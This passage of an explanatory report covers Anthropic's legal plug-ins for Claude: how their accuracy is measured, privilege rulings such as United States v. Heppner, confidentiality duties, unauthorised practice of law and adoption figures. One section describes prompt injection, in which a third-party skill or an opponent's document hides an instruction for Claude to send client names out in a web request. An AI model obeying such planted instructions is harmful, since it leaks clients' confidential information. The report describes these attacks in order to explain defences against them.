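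In the liability cap example, a hurried lawyer might well keep the change from "three" to "twelve" months. That change would count as a success in Microsoft's figure even though it doesn't achieve the company's position. The figure also gives a corrected comma the same weight as a new liability clause.

More importantly, the share of suggested edits that lawyers keep doesn't account for problems the tool missed. Suppose a contract departs from the playbook in ten places, and the tool suggests edits for five of them. If the lawyer keeps four, that share is 80%, but six of the ten problems are still in the contract.

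A deleted edit isn't necessarily wrong either, because a lawyer may remove a good one when the deal is urgent or the supplier has already refused the point. Anthropic advises legal departments to measure how often lawyers keep Claude's drafts, which has the same weaknesses. A better check is for a second lawyer to review a sample of the contracts without seeing the AI's suggestions, and then to compare the lawyer's list of problems with the AI's.

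### Trials of people working with AI

Anthropic expects a lawyer to review everything Claude produces, so the accuracy of the lawyer and the tool together matters more than the tool's accuracy alone. Only a few controlled trials have measured this, and most found clearer gains in speed than in quality.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. If a person doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, a court can rule for the debt collector by default, so somebody has to check that the collector's documents support the claim. In a randomised trial, people who used a purpose-built AI assistant did this work faster and more accurately. The researchers believe theirs may be the first legal trial to find meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy.

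The assistant highlighted passages in the documents and cited its sources. An earlier trial with 206 law students, which the researchers summarise, suggests that this design matters. Students who received AI highlighting of legal complaints finished 30% sooner with no measurable loss of quality, while those who received only AI summaries were neither faster nor better. Claude's contract memos should help in a similar way because they quote the clause beside the playbook's position, whereas a two-line summary in a chat channel gives the reader much less to check.

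The other trials in that summary found less. In 2024, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students drafting assignments with or without GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work changed little. In a 2025 test, four software lawyers saved a lot of time by using AI to check whether datasets' licences allowed a particular use. This task is close to contract review, but the study didn't measure how accuracy changed, and four people are too few to show how a typical lawyer would do.

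None of these trials tested lawyers redlining a supplier contract against a playbook. Reviewing a default judgment is also more uniform than negotiating a contract, so the accuracy gains may not carry over.

Confident mistakes make human review harder. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often they made errors with high confidence. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Meta AI often applied old versions of the law while rating its own confidence at an average of 9.1 out of 10.

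In a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The students described their own habits, so the survey can't prove that bad experiences made them more careful. If they did, users of better models might check less because they rarely see an invented case, even though the models still leave out important points.

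Checking also takes time because models write long answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words per answer on Legal Research Bench, while the attorneys' reference answers averaged 536.

### What is known about the May plug-ins

A plug-in's results depend on the model, the sources it can search and the written instructions it follows. The existing tests cover the first two reasonably well.

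Search improved the research scores so much that the choice of connectors matters. Someone who uses the Litigation Legal plug-in with CourtListener has roughly the tools that Drozdov and colleagues gave their models. The benchmark scores probably overstate the accuracy someone would get from Employment Legal without adding a source of case law.

Much less is known about the instructions. OpenAI's test is the nearest comparison, but Astra for Law added a search index and instructions together, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

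Harvey's results offer some indirect evidence that instructions requiring a second check might help. Grupen and colleagues found that models that checked a draft and then revised it had pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, which is a lot when the best model passed only 7.1%. Models that never went back to their drafts scored 1.2 points lower. But better models may check their work more often, in which case the checking wouldn't explain the whole difference.

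The Commercial Legal plug-in's instructions could also do harm, because several of them conflict. No test shows how often Claude follows the right one, stops before sending a contract or puts the correct source tag on a citation. A high score for legal research doesn't show that Claude does these things reliably, because a model may know the law and still skip a step.

Thomson Reuters has tested its product more directly. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 complex tasks. The company chose the tasks, so an outside test would be more convincing, but the attorneys did judge the product that customers use.

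A legal department could test the NDA tool on old agreements that its lawyers have already reviewed. It would run each agreement through the same Claude model twice, once with the plug-in and once with only the playbook attached. The difference between the results would show what the plug-in's instructions add.

The most dangerous error is a green rating for an agreement that should have been yellow or red, and it can easily go undetected in a small sample. If Claude flagged all 30 problem agreements in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, the department would need to test Claude on about 300 problem agreements without a miss.

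## Confidentiality, privilege and use without a lawyer

When Claude reviews a contract or a witness statement, the text goes to a computer outside the law firm, usually one run by Anthropic or a cloud company. A lawyer has a professional duty to keep client information confidential. In a lawsuit or prosecution, attorney-client privilege and work-product protection help determine which documents the other side can obtain.

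Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for legal advice. A client who shows such a communication to an outsider usually loses the protection. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts. If a manager emails her company's lawyer that she backdated a letter, an opponent can't demand the email but can ask her under oath whether she backdated the letter.

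Work-product protection covers material prepared for a current or expected lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes on which witnesses to call. It is harder to lose than privilege, because showing the notes to an outsider generally ends the protection only if an opponent is then likely to see them. But a memo Claude writes about a supplier contract when nobody expects a lawsuit isn't work product, so the company would have to rely on privilege to keep it from a later opponent.

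### The ruling in *United States v. Heppner*

Bradley Heppner was the chairman of GWG Holdings, a US company that sold bonds to small investors. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding GWG's investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers hadn't asked him to. He typed in some information they had given him and later shared the reports with them.

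FBI agents searched his home in early November 2025 and seized about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges. His lawyers claimed the documents were protected, and prosecutors agreed not to read them until the court decided. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled for the prosecution on 10 February 2026 and gave his reasons a week later in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Rakoff knew of no earlier US decision on the question.

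Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of the three requirements for attorney-client privilege. Heppner had been communicating with Claude, which isn't a lawyer, and that alone defeated the claim. Some commentators had compared Claude to an online word processor, but Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either. He said privilege depends on a relationship of trust with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline.

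The exchanges weren't confidential either. Rakoff cited Anthropic's February 2025 privacy policy, which he read as saying that the company collected users' prompts and Claude's replies, trained Claude on them, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Any privileged information from Heppner's lawyers lost its protection when he typed it into Claude.

Rakoff called the remaining requirement, the purpose of the communication, a closer question. The defence said Heppner had used Claude in order to talk to his lawyers. Because his lawyers hadn't told him to use it, Rakoff asked instead whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Sending the results to his lawyers afterwards made no difference, because an unprivileged document doesn't become privileged when a lawyer receives it.

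The work-product claim failed because, in Rakoff's view, the rule exists to protect lawyers' thinking and covers only material that lawyers or their agents prepare. Heppner's lawyers conceded that his reports had affected their strategy but had not reflected it when he wrote them. Rakoff disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which another judge in the same court had taken a broader view.

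The ruling didn't settle whether a jury should see the documents. According to Law360's *USA v. Heppner*, Rakoff suggested they could cause problems if prosecutors used them at trial. A jury convicted Heppner in May of securities fraud and three other offences. The court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, 2026, *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*).

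### Later rulings

Several courts have since protected people's exchanges with AI. *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, the law firm Baker Donelson's survey of decisions from the first half of 2026, calls *Heppner* the outlier. The decisions it covers all come from trial courts, so they don't bind other courts.

| Case | Court | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* | Federal court in Michigan | A plaintiff without a lawyer | The defendants couldn't obtain the AI material |
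| *Morgan v. V2X* | Federal court in Colorado | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Work-product protection applied, but he had to name any AI tool to which he had uploaded confidential information |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy* | Texas Business Court | An executive of the company that was suing | The court protected most of the chats, but the company had to list the evidence it had shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward* | New York court | A defendant without a lawyer | The court cancelled a subpoena to OpenAI for the defendant's ChatGPT material |

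These courts departed from Rakoff on work product but not on attorney-client privilege, where his main point still holds. According to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*, the court in *Warner* reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons", so using one didn't put the material in an opponent's hands. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a woman without a lawyer kept ChatGPT open while she testified and claimed attorney-client privilege when asked about it. The court told her there was no privilege without an attorney.

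Baker Donelson attributes the split to whether the person who used AI was also acting as their own lawyer. That explanation fits *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Assini*, but not *Tate Group*, because a company generally can't appear in court without a lawyer. The judge in *Tate Group* relied on a Texas rule that covers material prepared "by or for a party", according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery*. The federal rule for civil cases has similar wording, so someone who has a lawyer but consults Claude independently has a reasonable but uncertain argument for protection in a civil case.

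On the other side, the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends *Heppner* on the ground that Claude is more than a tool because it answers. For privilege, whether Claude is called a tool probably matters less than the lack of a lawyer in the conversation.

### When a lawyer directs the use

Rakoff wrote that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, because Claude might then arguably have worked like a trained professional acting as the lawyer's agent. He cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision that extended privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. Rakoff's remark wasn't part of the ruling, so lawyers can use it as an argument, but courts don't have to follow it.

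National Law Review reads *Heppner* as depending on two facts, the consumer privacy terms and the absence of a lawyer's direction, and concludes that changing either one changes the analysis. This overstates the effect of changing only the account, because on a business account with stricter terms, Heppner still wouldn't have been communicating with a lawyer.

This matters for Anthropic's Commercial Legal plug-in, which salespeople and buyers can use on their own. Suppose a salesperson asks Claude why an agreement is risky and receives a frank list of the company's weak points. If the company's lawyer set up the review and asked for the list in order to give advice, the company has a fair argument for privilege. If the salesperson was only curious, the argument is much weaker. Labeling the document "privileged" doesn't change that, so a personnel manager also takes a risk by using Employment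 Legal's "privileged investigation memo" without involving a lawyer.

Even when a lawyer directs the work, an expert witness's use of AI may have to be disclosed to the other side. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the court ordered the release of an expert's prompts because she had used AI to narrow down the documents she worked from. Choosing those documents was part of her method, which opponents may examine. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling on prompts written by an expert's team, which had kept no complete record of them. Lawyers who let an expert use Claude should have the expert save every prompt from the start.

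### Access to a folder counts as sharing it

Lawsuits often involve confidential documents from the other side. A court can issue a protective order that limits what the recipient may do with them, and some of these orders now cover AI.

On 2 December 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled that Alan Tillman had broken such an order by giving an AI agent access to a folder (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). Airbnb was suing Tillman, who had no lawyer, over a trademark. The order required anyone who intended to submit confidential material to an AI tool to certify in writing that they could delete the material later, that no unauthorised person could see it, and that the tool was secure. Tillman argued that he had uploaded nothing: he kept Airbnb's files on his own drive and let OpenAI's Codex, a desktop agent, use the folder.

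Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving Codex access to the documents amounted to submitting them. Codex had reviewed at least one of them, a report by Airbnb's expert. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay the company's costs for the sanctions motion, but she refused to ban AI from the whole case.

Claude Cowork also works in folders that the user opens to it, so a lawyer can't assume that files are outside such an order just because they are stored on the computer. The deletion promise is also hard to make. Tillman could erase his own copies, but he said he couldn't certify what happened in the provider's backups. A law firm would need written assurance from Anthropic about its backups before making the same promise to a court.

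### Formal Opinion 512 and the choice of account

The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, its main guidance on lawyers' use of generative AI, in July 2024. The opinion applies the ABA's model rules of conduct, which individual states adapt and enforce. The rules' duty of confidentiality is broader than privilege because it covers all information about a client's case, whatever its source.

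Under the opinion, a lawyer must understand how an AI tool handles data before entering client information. That means reading the terms and privacy policy or asking someone who understands them. If the tool learns from what users enter, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent first. The lawyer has to explain why the tool is useful, what information it will receive, and how others might use that information against the client. A standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough. A lawyer doesn't need consent to ask a general question that includes no client information.

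The type of Claude account therefore matters. The Free, Pro and Max plans fall under consumer terms. Since autumn 2025, Anthropic has let users of these plans choose whether it may train on their chats. If they agree, it may keep the data for up to five years. If they refuse, it normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, though it may keep chats flagged by its safety systems for longer. The Team and Enterprise plans and the programming interface fall under commercial terms, and Anthropic doesn't train on these customers' content by default. Enterprise customers can also set how long Anthropic keeps their data.

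A lawyer on the Pro plan can address the ABA's main concern by opting out of model training. Opting out doesn't fully address Rakoff's concern, because he also relied on Anthropic's right to disclose users' data. The policy he cited predates the autumn 2025 change, so another court would have to look at the terms in force when the user wrote the prompts.

A court can still order Anthropic to produce conversations covered by business terms. In the *Concord* lawsuit, Anthropic had to produce a large sample of Claude records, even though the people who wrote the prompts weren't parties to the case. A lawyer with especially sensitive material should ask how long Anthropic keeps it, since a court can't order the company to produce what it has already deleted.

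### What the plug-ins do to protect information

Anthropic's plug-ins have Claude stop for approval before it sends or files anything. Every plug-in can connect to the chat program Slack, where Claude can post messages. A privileged memo may lose its protection if Claude posts it in a channel that includes an outside consultant, so the lawyer should check who is in the channel, as well as the text, before approving.

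In Word, Claude can remove internal comments before a draft goes to the other side. Suppose a lawyer has written beside a liability clause that the company would accept a cap of six months' fees. If Claude misses that comment, the supplier learns the company's fallback and has no reason to offer more. The lawyer should check the outgoing copy for leftover comments.

The nine practice-area plug-ins also have a command for managing "matter workspaces", which keep the work for each case or client separate. The ABA's opinion warns that even within one firm, an AI tool might reveal one client's information to lawyers working for another, including lawyers whom the firm has barred from the first client's case.

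The separation isn't complete, because each plug-in has only one practice profile, which all its skills read. If a law firm records one client's negotiating limits there, Claude could use them in another client's contract. Client-specific positions therefore belong in the matter's own files. The document connectors' access limits don't help when a lawyer works for both clients and can open both sets of files. An administrator can provide stronger protection by blocking access in the firm's document system.

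#### Reviewing skills by outside authors

Lawyers can install skills that others have written, and public collections already list dozens. Anthropic warns that nobody certifies them and that an installed skill can access the lawyer's case files, practice profile and research connectors. A skill for summarising leases could contain a hidden instruction for Claude to copy client names into a web request. Security researchers call this prompt injection because the attacker inserts instructions into text that the model reads.

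The Legal Builder Hub plug-in reviews each skill before installing it. It scans for hidden content and injected instructions, and it accepts only approved sources, publishers, connectors and licences unless the user chooses a permissive mode. It then locks the skill to the version it checked and reviews any update, because an author could add something harmful later. It logs what the user installed and the result of each review. If the user isn't a lawyer, the Hub refers them to their legal contact and offers no "install anyway" button.

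The Hub doesn't protect users who copy a skill file directly into Claude, because that skips its review. A harmful instruction in ordinary language may also look harmless, since a legal skill may legitimately need to read client files and send summaries. The Hub can warn that a skill's legal references are overdue for checking, but a recent check date doesn't prove that they are right.

The review also covers only skills, but an opponent's contract or a web page that Claude reads during normal work can contain hidden instructions too. While Claude reads outside documents, a firm can limit the damage by disconnecting tools that send messages.

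### Tools for people without a lawyer

Most of Claude for Legal relies on a lawyer being available to check the output, but a tenant facing eviction may have nobody to ask. Four of the May connectors are meant for the public, including the Free Law Project's link to the court records in CourtListener. That link can help the tenant find decisions in cases like hers, but she has to work out which ones matter.

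Courtroom5's connector, which covers all 50 states, is more practical. It asks about the user's case and state, calculates deadlines and suggests the next step. Anthropic describes Courtroom5, like Descrybe, as free or low-cost but also as a "customer subscription", so users may want to check the price. Another of the four, BoardWise, helps nurses and other licensed professionals answer complaints made about them to their state boards.

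Confidentiality rules can also restrict people without a lawyer. In *Morgan*, the court allowed the parties to use AI on confidential evidence only if the provider had promised by contract not to train on it or disclose it, and to delete it on request. The judge acknowledged that this ruled out most free and cheap tools and might disadvantage people representing themselves. A large company can meet these conditions with an Enterprise account, but the tenant may have to either pay for a business plan or read the other side's confidential documents without AI.

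#### Law school clinics and legal aid

In a law school clinic, students supervised by a professor who is a lawyer help people who can't afford one. The Legal Clinic plug-in has Claude organise the first interview with a client, flag conflicts of interest, and look for problems outside the original complaint. A tenant who comes about an eviction may also have a claim for unpaid wages. Claude then helps the student draft memos and plain-language letters, tracks deadlines, and prepares handover notes when the term ends.

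The professor can choose a formal review queue. In Anthropic's *supervisor-review-queue* (2026), the professor sees what is waiting, by urgency and by student, and can approve a document, edit and approve it, or return it with a note. Claude logs each decision. In Anthropic's example, the professor returns a document because the local rules on delivering court papers have changed, which a student using Claude could easily miss.

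The queue is one of three ways to supervise, and the other two are lighter. If eight students each submit three documents a week and the professor spends 20 minutes reading each one, the queue takes eight hours a week. Faster drafting helps a clinic take on more clients only if the professor can keep up or can safely review some documents less closely.

Anthropic also tells clinics to check their Claude plan's retention and training policies before using real client information. Its *Legal clinic* directs questions to the supervising attorney and the school's IT or ethics office. A student who does clinic work on a personal Pro account could break the clinic's rules even if every document passes through the queue.

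Legal aid clinics, public defenders and nonprofit legal services can apply for large discounts through Anthropic's Claude for Nonprofits programme. The tenant benefits from the discount only if one of these organisations takes her case. Seth Chandler predicted, in the launch-week post that beSpacific quoted, that the clinic plug-in could lower the cost of legal aid work.

### Unauthorised practice of law

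Every US state limits the practice of law to licensed lawyers, with some exceptions. Definitions vary, but most states let anyone publish general legal information and reserve advice about a particular person's situation for lawyers. For example, a website may explain how long tenants have to respond to an eviction claim, but if Claude reads a tenant's court papers and tells her which defence to raise, that is much closer to a lawyer's work.

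A federal court in Texas faced this question in 1999, when it ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms from the user's answers, amounted to unauthorised practice of law. The Texas legislature quickly exempted software that clearly tells users it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its plug-ins, but a warning that is sufficient in Texas may not be enough in another state.

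In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a disability claim she had already settled. The complaint concerns the insurer's cost of answering her court filings more than any harm to her.

In 2026, New York legislators considered a bill, S7263, that would make a chatbot's owner liable for harm caused by advice that only a licensed professional may give. Telling users they are talking to a machine wouldn't be a defence. The Federal Trade Commission took a narrower approach with DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Under an order finalised in 2025, the company paid $193,000 and had to stop claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

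Supporters of wider access argue that many people will never have a lawyer, so their realistic alternative to Claude is a web search or no help. Anthropic says legal services are out of reach for many people and small businesses and that the gap is widening. The tenant may be better off reading an imperfect explanation of her court papers than ignoring them, because she can lose by default if she doesn't respond.

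Critics reply that a lawyer who gives bad advice can lose their licence and may have to compensate the client, whereas a chatbot has no licence. People without lawyers are also less able to spot a mistake, especially an omission. They already account for most of the cases in Charlotin's database.

The strength of each argument depends on the task. The tenant can confirm a filing deadline with the court clerk, and she can tell whether a letter describes her situation correctly. She is much less able to judge whether to accept a settlement that gives up her other claims. A broad liability rule like New York's might discourage bad advice on the settlement, but it could also lead AI companies to block simpler questions about deadlines and letters.

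## Lawyers' use of Claude and the comparison with coding

Anthropic sold AI to programmers before it turned to lawyers, and its legal tools run on the same foundation. Claude Code, its product for programmers, is an agent that can write software, run it and fix errors. Anthropic titled its January launch post for Cowork "Claude Code for the rest of your work". The developer Simon Willison had already been calling Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, because an agent that can run commands can do almost anything on a computer. He thought it mainly needed a different interface.

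In a webinar that Anthropic held for legal teams in April, Mark Pike described Cowork as "the same engine" as Claude Code without the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Pike is an associate general counsel at Anthropic and leads its legal product. He also said that Anthropic's models had been the best in the world at coding for the past eighteen months. *First Coders, Now Lawyers?*, a report by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, likewise presented the May release as a move into law by a company that had already transformed coding.

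Law is one of several professions Anthropic has approached in this way. On 24 February it released Cowork tools for human resources, investment banking and design, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026). Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue that law is the "gateway drug" for AI in professional services, because legal work connects every other part of a business (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Harvey's strategic evolution*). The Commercial Legal plug-in fits that argument, because Anthropic built its NDA tool for sales staff as well as lawyers.

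Pike told the webinar that Anthropic did not need to "fine tune models to give Claude the engineer a legal degree". Fine-tuning is extra training on specialised examples. In his view, a model that is good at coding can do legal work once it has the tools lawyers use, such as research databases and document systems.

Vals AI's research test supports part of this. Search tools helped Claude a lot, but the best Claude models still fail nearly half the questions.

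### Where code and contracts differ

Contracts, like programs, define a term once and use it in many places, so a change in one part can break another. Both also go through many versions. Maggie Russo, who works with Anthropic's legal customers, compared Claude's panel in Word to a code editor that shows each change as the programmer makes it. A model that can follow definitions through a large program and make a small edit without disturbing the rest should be able to do much the same in a long contract.

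But a programmer can run a program to see whether it works. Suppose Claude writes a program to calculate cancellation deadlines. The programmer adds a test using the software subscription from the earlier example, which the customer must cancel by 1 April 2027. If the program returns 2 April, the test fails almost immediately, and Claude can correct the code and rerun the test without waiting for a person.

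Nothing similar happens when Claude changes the liability cap in that subscription from "three" to "twelve" months' fees paid. The clause reads well and both sides sign. The customer may never notice the mistake unless the software fails. If it fails after two months, the customer discovers that it can recover far less than its playbook called for.

Mistakes in contracts are also harder to correct. A software company can usually release a fix when it finds a bug. A customer that finds a bad clause after signing can change it only if the supplier agrees, and the supplier benefits from keeping it.

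Software tests catch many ordinary mistakes with little effort, whereas lawyers have to do most of the equivalent checking by hand. Tests don't make software safe, because they cover only the situations someone thought of, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

### Which legal tasks have a quick check

Some legal tasks are much closer to code than others.

| Task | Quick check | What remains uncertain |
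|---|---|---|
| Copying a quotation | Search for the words in the source | Whether the passage supports the argument |
| Updating a cross-reference | Open the clause it points to | Whether the two clauses make sense together |
| Calculating a deadline | Repeat the calculation from the contract's dates | Whether an amendment changed those dates |
| Finding a term, such as the length of a non-compete | Read the exact wording | Whether a court would enforce it |
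| Judging the risk of a clause | None | How likely a loss is, and how a court would read the clause |
| Deciding whether to insist on a point | None | How far the other side would really go |
| Choosing whether to settle a lawsuit | None | How the case would have ended otherwise |

Ordinary software can do some of the quick checks. The contract-drafting company Definely offers a connector that finds definitions, checks cross-references and shows how an edit affects the rest of an agreement. Anthropic describes the connector as "deterministic", meaning it gives the same result every time for the same document. It is probably the closest thing in the May release to the automatic checks programmers rely on.

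The ready-made tools Anthropic added in October cover both kinds of task. Tabular review builds a table of terms from a set of contracts and links each entry to the exact wording, so a lawyer can check an entry in seconds. Another tool puts upcoming regulations on a timeline and ranks them by their likely effect on the company. It links each regulation to its source, but a lawyer who has read the source still needs to know the business to judge the ranking.

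The citation checker does both. A lawyer can confirm a misquotation or a wrong page number at a glance, but has to read the cited decision to confirm that it doesn't support the claim, as in the *Farris* brief.

In its deployment guide, Anthropic advises legal teams to start with document-heavy work that follows a standard form, and to avoid trying Claude on new or high-stakes matters "without strong human review". Pike made a similar distinction in an interview for Stanford Law School's *How Agentic AI Is Redefining the Role of the Product Counsel*. He said Anthropic's lawyers automate guidance for product teams, but "the judgment at each gate" stays with a person, which is a more modest claim than the slogan about coding suggests.

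### Anthropic's own legal department

*'I absolutely rely on Claude'* (Hargreaves, 2026) reports that Anthropic's legal department grew from five people in 2023 to nearly 100 by August 2026. Pike told the webinar that the first legal plug-in came from an attempt to find the department's busywork. He had Claude read 742 requests colleagues had sent the lawyers, and it identified NDAs and questions about open-source software as taking up much of the lawyers' time. The results he showed on screen used invented data to protect the real requests, so they don't show how common each kind was.

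The deployment guide describes four workflows that the department now uses. The table adds Pike's figure for redlining.

| Work | What Claude does | What the lawyer does | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy impact assessments, which examine how a project will use personal data | Reads earlier assessments and drafts a new one | Reviews and finishes the draft | From about two hours to thirty minutes each |
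| Marketing review | Flags overstated claims, doubtful statistics and other problems, rates each one and suggests fixes | Reads the material after the marketer has used the tool | From two or three days to 24 hours |
| Requests to take outside work or join a nonprofit board | Compares the request with the conflict-of-interest policy and recommends an outcome | Approves or rejects the recommendation | No figure |
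| Contract redlining | Compares versions and suggests wording from the playbook | Reviews the edits | From hours to twenty minutes |

The privacy figure measures the time saved on each assessment, while the marketing figure measures how much sooner a marketer gets an answer. Marketers now do part of the checking themselves before they submit a draft, so the company may not have saved any working time overall.

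The guide also has no comparison group. Marketing requests might have moved faster because the department had hired more lawyers, or because it had tidied up its forms and procedures, as companies often do when they introduce a new tool. To separate these effects, Anthropic could have sent some requests through the old process and some through the new one during the same weeks.

The larger gap in the guide is its lack of information about quality. As with redlining, it gives no count of documents or mistakes. Saving an hour and a half on each of 20 privacy assessments saves 30 hours, but the company would lose all of that time if Claude overlooked one use of personal data and correcting the mistake later took 30 hours.

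Some mistakes would be hard for the department to count. Pike described a colleague who used to spend two hours a day summarising regulatory news and now has Claude produce a daily digest for the whole team. Readers can follow up anything that looks wrong in the digest, but they won't see a new rule that Claude left out.

Anthropic's lawyers also work in unusually good conditions. They can ask the people who build Claude for help, and Pike wrote the first plug-in himself. He tells other lawyers not to use the plug-in "out of the box" and compares it to a suit that needs tailoring. A small firm with nobody to adapt it will probably save less, at least at first.

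### What the adoption figures count

More than 20,000 people registered for the April webinar, which Pike called the largest legal session Anthropic had ever held. *Even as hallucinations show up in legal filings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) calls them "more than 20,000 legal professionals", though registrants weren't necessarily lawyers. The figure shows that many people wanted to learn about Claude, but not how many attended or used it on a client's case.

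Anthropic's claim that legal professionals are its most engaged Cowork users is better evidence of use. Pike said in Artificial Lawyer's *AL Interview* (2026) that legal had become the top job function among Cowork's heaviest users, with more than three times the usage of any other. He was probably comparing legal with fields such as marketing and finance, since programmers have Claude Code.

Pike didn't say how Anthropic measured usage. It could have counted people, tasks, hours or the amount of text Claude processed. Lawyers would look especially active by the last measure, so some of their threefold lead may come from long documents. A lawyer who has Claude read 200 contracts uses far more computing power than a marketer who asks for ten slogans, even if both spend the same time at the keyboard. Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Subsidizing Lawyers—For Now. Build Before the Meter Starts* (2026),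 an opinion article, calls legal work the heaviest computing load in the enterprise.

#### Surveys

Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by FTI Consulting and the legal software company Relativity, in which 87% of general counsel reported generative AI use in their teams, up from 44% a year earlier and 20% in 2023. The most common uses were summarising documents (83%), identifying contract clauses (63%) and transcription (53%).

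The survey is only partly independent of Anthropic. Relativity sells AI for legal work and supplied one of the May connectors, so it also gains if legal departments believe their peers have adopted AI. The survey covers generative AI in general and doesn't show how many departments use Claude.

The 87% is also a share of departments, so a department with one AI user counts the same as one where everybody uses AI daily. For example, if ten departments have 20 lawyers each, and one lawyer in each of nine departments uses AI while nobody in the tenth does, then 90% of the departments use AI but only 4.5% of the lawyers do. The true share of lawyers is surely higher than that, but we can't calculate it from the survey figure.

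Lawyers can check Claude's work fairly quickly in two of their three leading uses, by comparing a clause with the contract or a transcript with the recording. Summaries are harder to check, because the reader has to know the document to notice what is missing.

#### Law firms

Freshfields, an international law firm, has the largest deployment that Anthropic described in May. Pike told Artificial Lawyer that the firm was making Claude available to thousands of lawyers in 33 offices, and that usage grew by about 500% in the first six weeks. Pike didn't give the starting level, and usage could have reached six times that level because more lawyers used Claude or because the same lawyers used it more. Fast growth is also normal while a firm is still handing out accounts.

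Freshfields is developing agents with Anthropic for multi-step legal tasks. Gerrit Beckhaus, a partner there, called Claude an "essential part" of the firm's own AI products. Holland & Knight, Quinn Emanuel and Crosby Legal also use Claude on live matters, according to Lichtenberg. Using Claude in client work is stronger evidence of adoption than registering for a webinar.

Success in coding carries over to law most directly when lawyers use Claude to build their own software, as happened at Quinn Emanuel. Christopher Kercher, a partner with almost no programming background, used Claude to build the firm's litigation platform because he needed it for a trial. He gave Claude a chronology, the main excerpts and the themes of the case, much as he would brief a partner who joined halfway through. He said the work was far beyond what he would have done alone.

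Part of that achievement was programming. Kercher could see whether the platform opened the right documents, as any software developer could. But whether Claude chose the best theme for a witness examination is a legal judgment, and a working platform is no evidence that it did.

Many other lawyers use Claude without a Claude account, through legal AI products from Harvey, Legora and Eve, which all build on Anthropic's models. A Harvey representative said that two thirds of the AmLaw 100, the highest-earning US law firms, use its product (Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Legal Launches, May Reshape the Legal Tech World*). A firm can appear in both Harvey's count and Anthropic's, so adding the two would overstate the number of firms.

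#### From use to benefit

The firms' statements in May gave no figures for hours saved, costs or error rates. Pike's most striking example was a team of two lawyers and two paralegals who represented a client for free in an elder abuse case against one of the 200 largest US firms. One of the paralegals built a tool on Claude that suggested lines of cross-examination during the trial, and the team won a large jury verdict.

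The story shows that a small team can use such a tool in a courtroom. It is weak evidence that the client won because of Claude, since the jury may have found for the client on the facts alone. The evidence is also weak because Pike heard the story from the paralegal, who wrote to him, and people whose tools didn't help at trial have less reason to write.

Lawyers can use AI heavily and still benefit little if they spend the saved time checking its output. According to Anthropic's case study of GC AI, a company that makes AI for legal teams, early models "didn't save time" for most lawyers, partly because they had to verify sources. Current models are much better, and controlled trials have found clear gains in speed, but checking still takes up some of the time saved.

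Clients may not receive all of the remaining benefit either. If a law firm bills by the hour and cuts a two-hour assessment to thirty minutes, its fee for that assessment falls by three quarters. The firm can pass on the saving, charge a fixed price or fill the time with other work. Pike told Stanford Law School that he expects cheaper legal work to create more of it, just as spreadsheets created more work for accountants. He hopes some of that work will be done for people who now appear in court without a lawyer.

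## Thomson Reuters, Harvey and other legal software companies

Several companies that helped Anthropic launch Claude for Legal also compete with it. Thomson Reuters and Harvey build on Claude and supply connectors for it, but they also want to sell to the same lawyers. Investors reacted to this competition months before the May release, when Anthropic had published only one small legal plug-in.

### The February sell-off

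Anthropic published that plug-in on Friday, 30 January 2026. On Tuesday, 3 February, shares in companies that sell information and software to professionals fell sharply. Most of the figures below come from Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). (Thomson Reuters owns Reuters.)

| Company | Main business | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
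| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Westlaw, CoCounsel, tax software, news | 15% to 18% |
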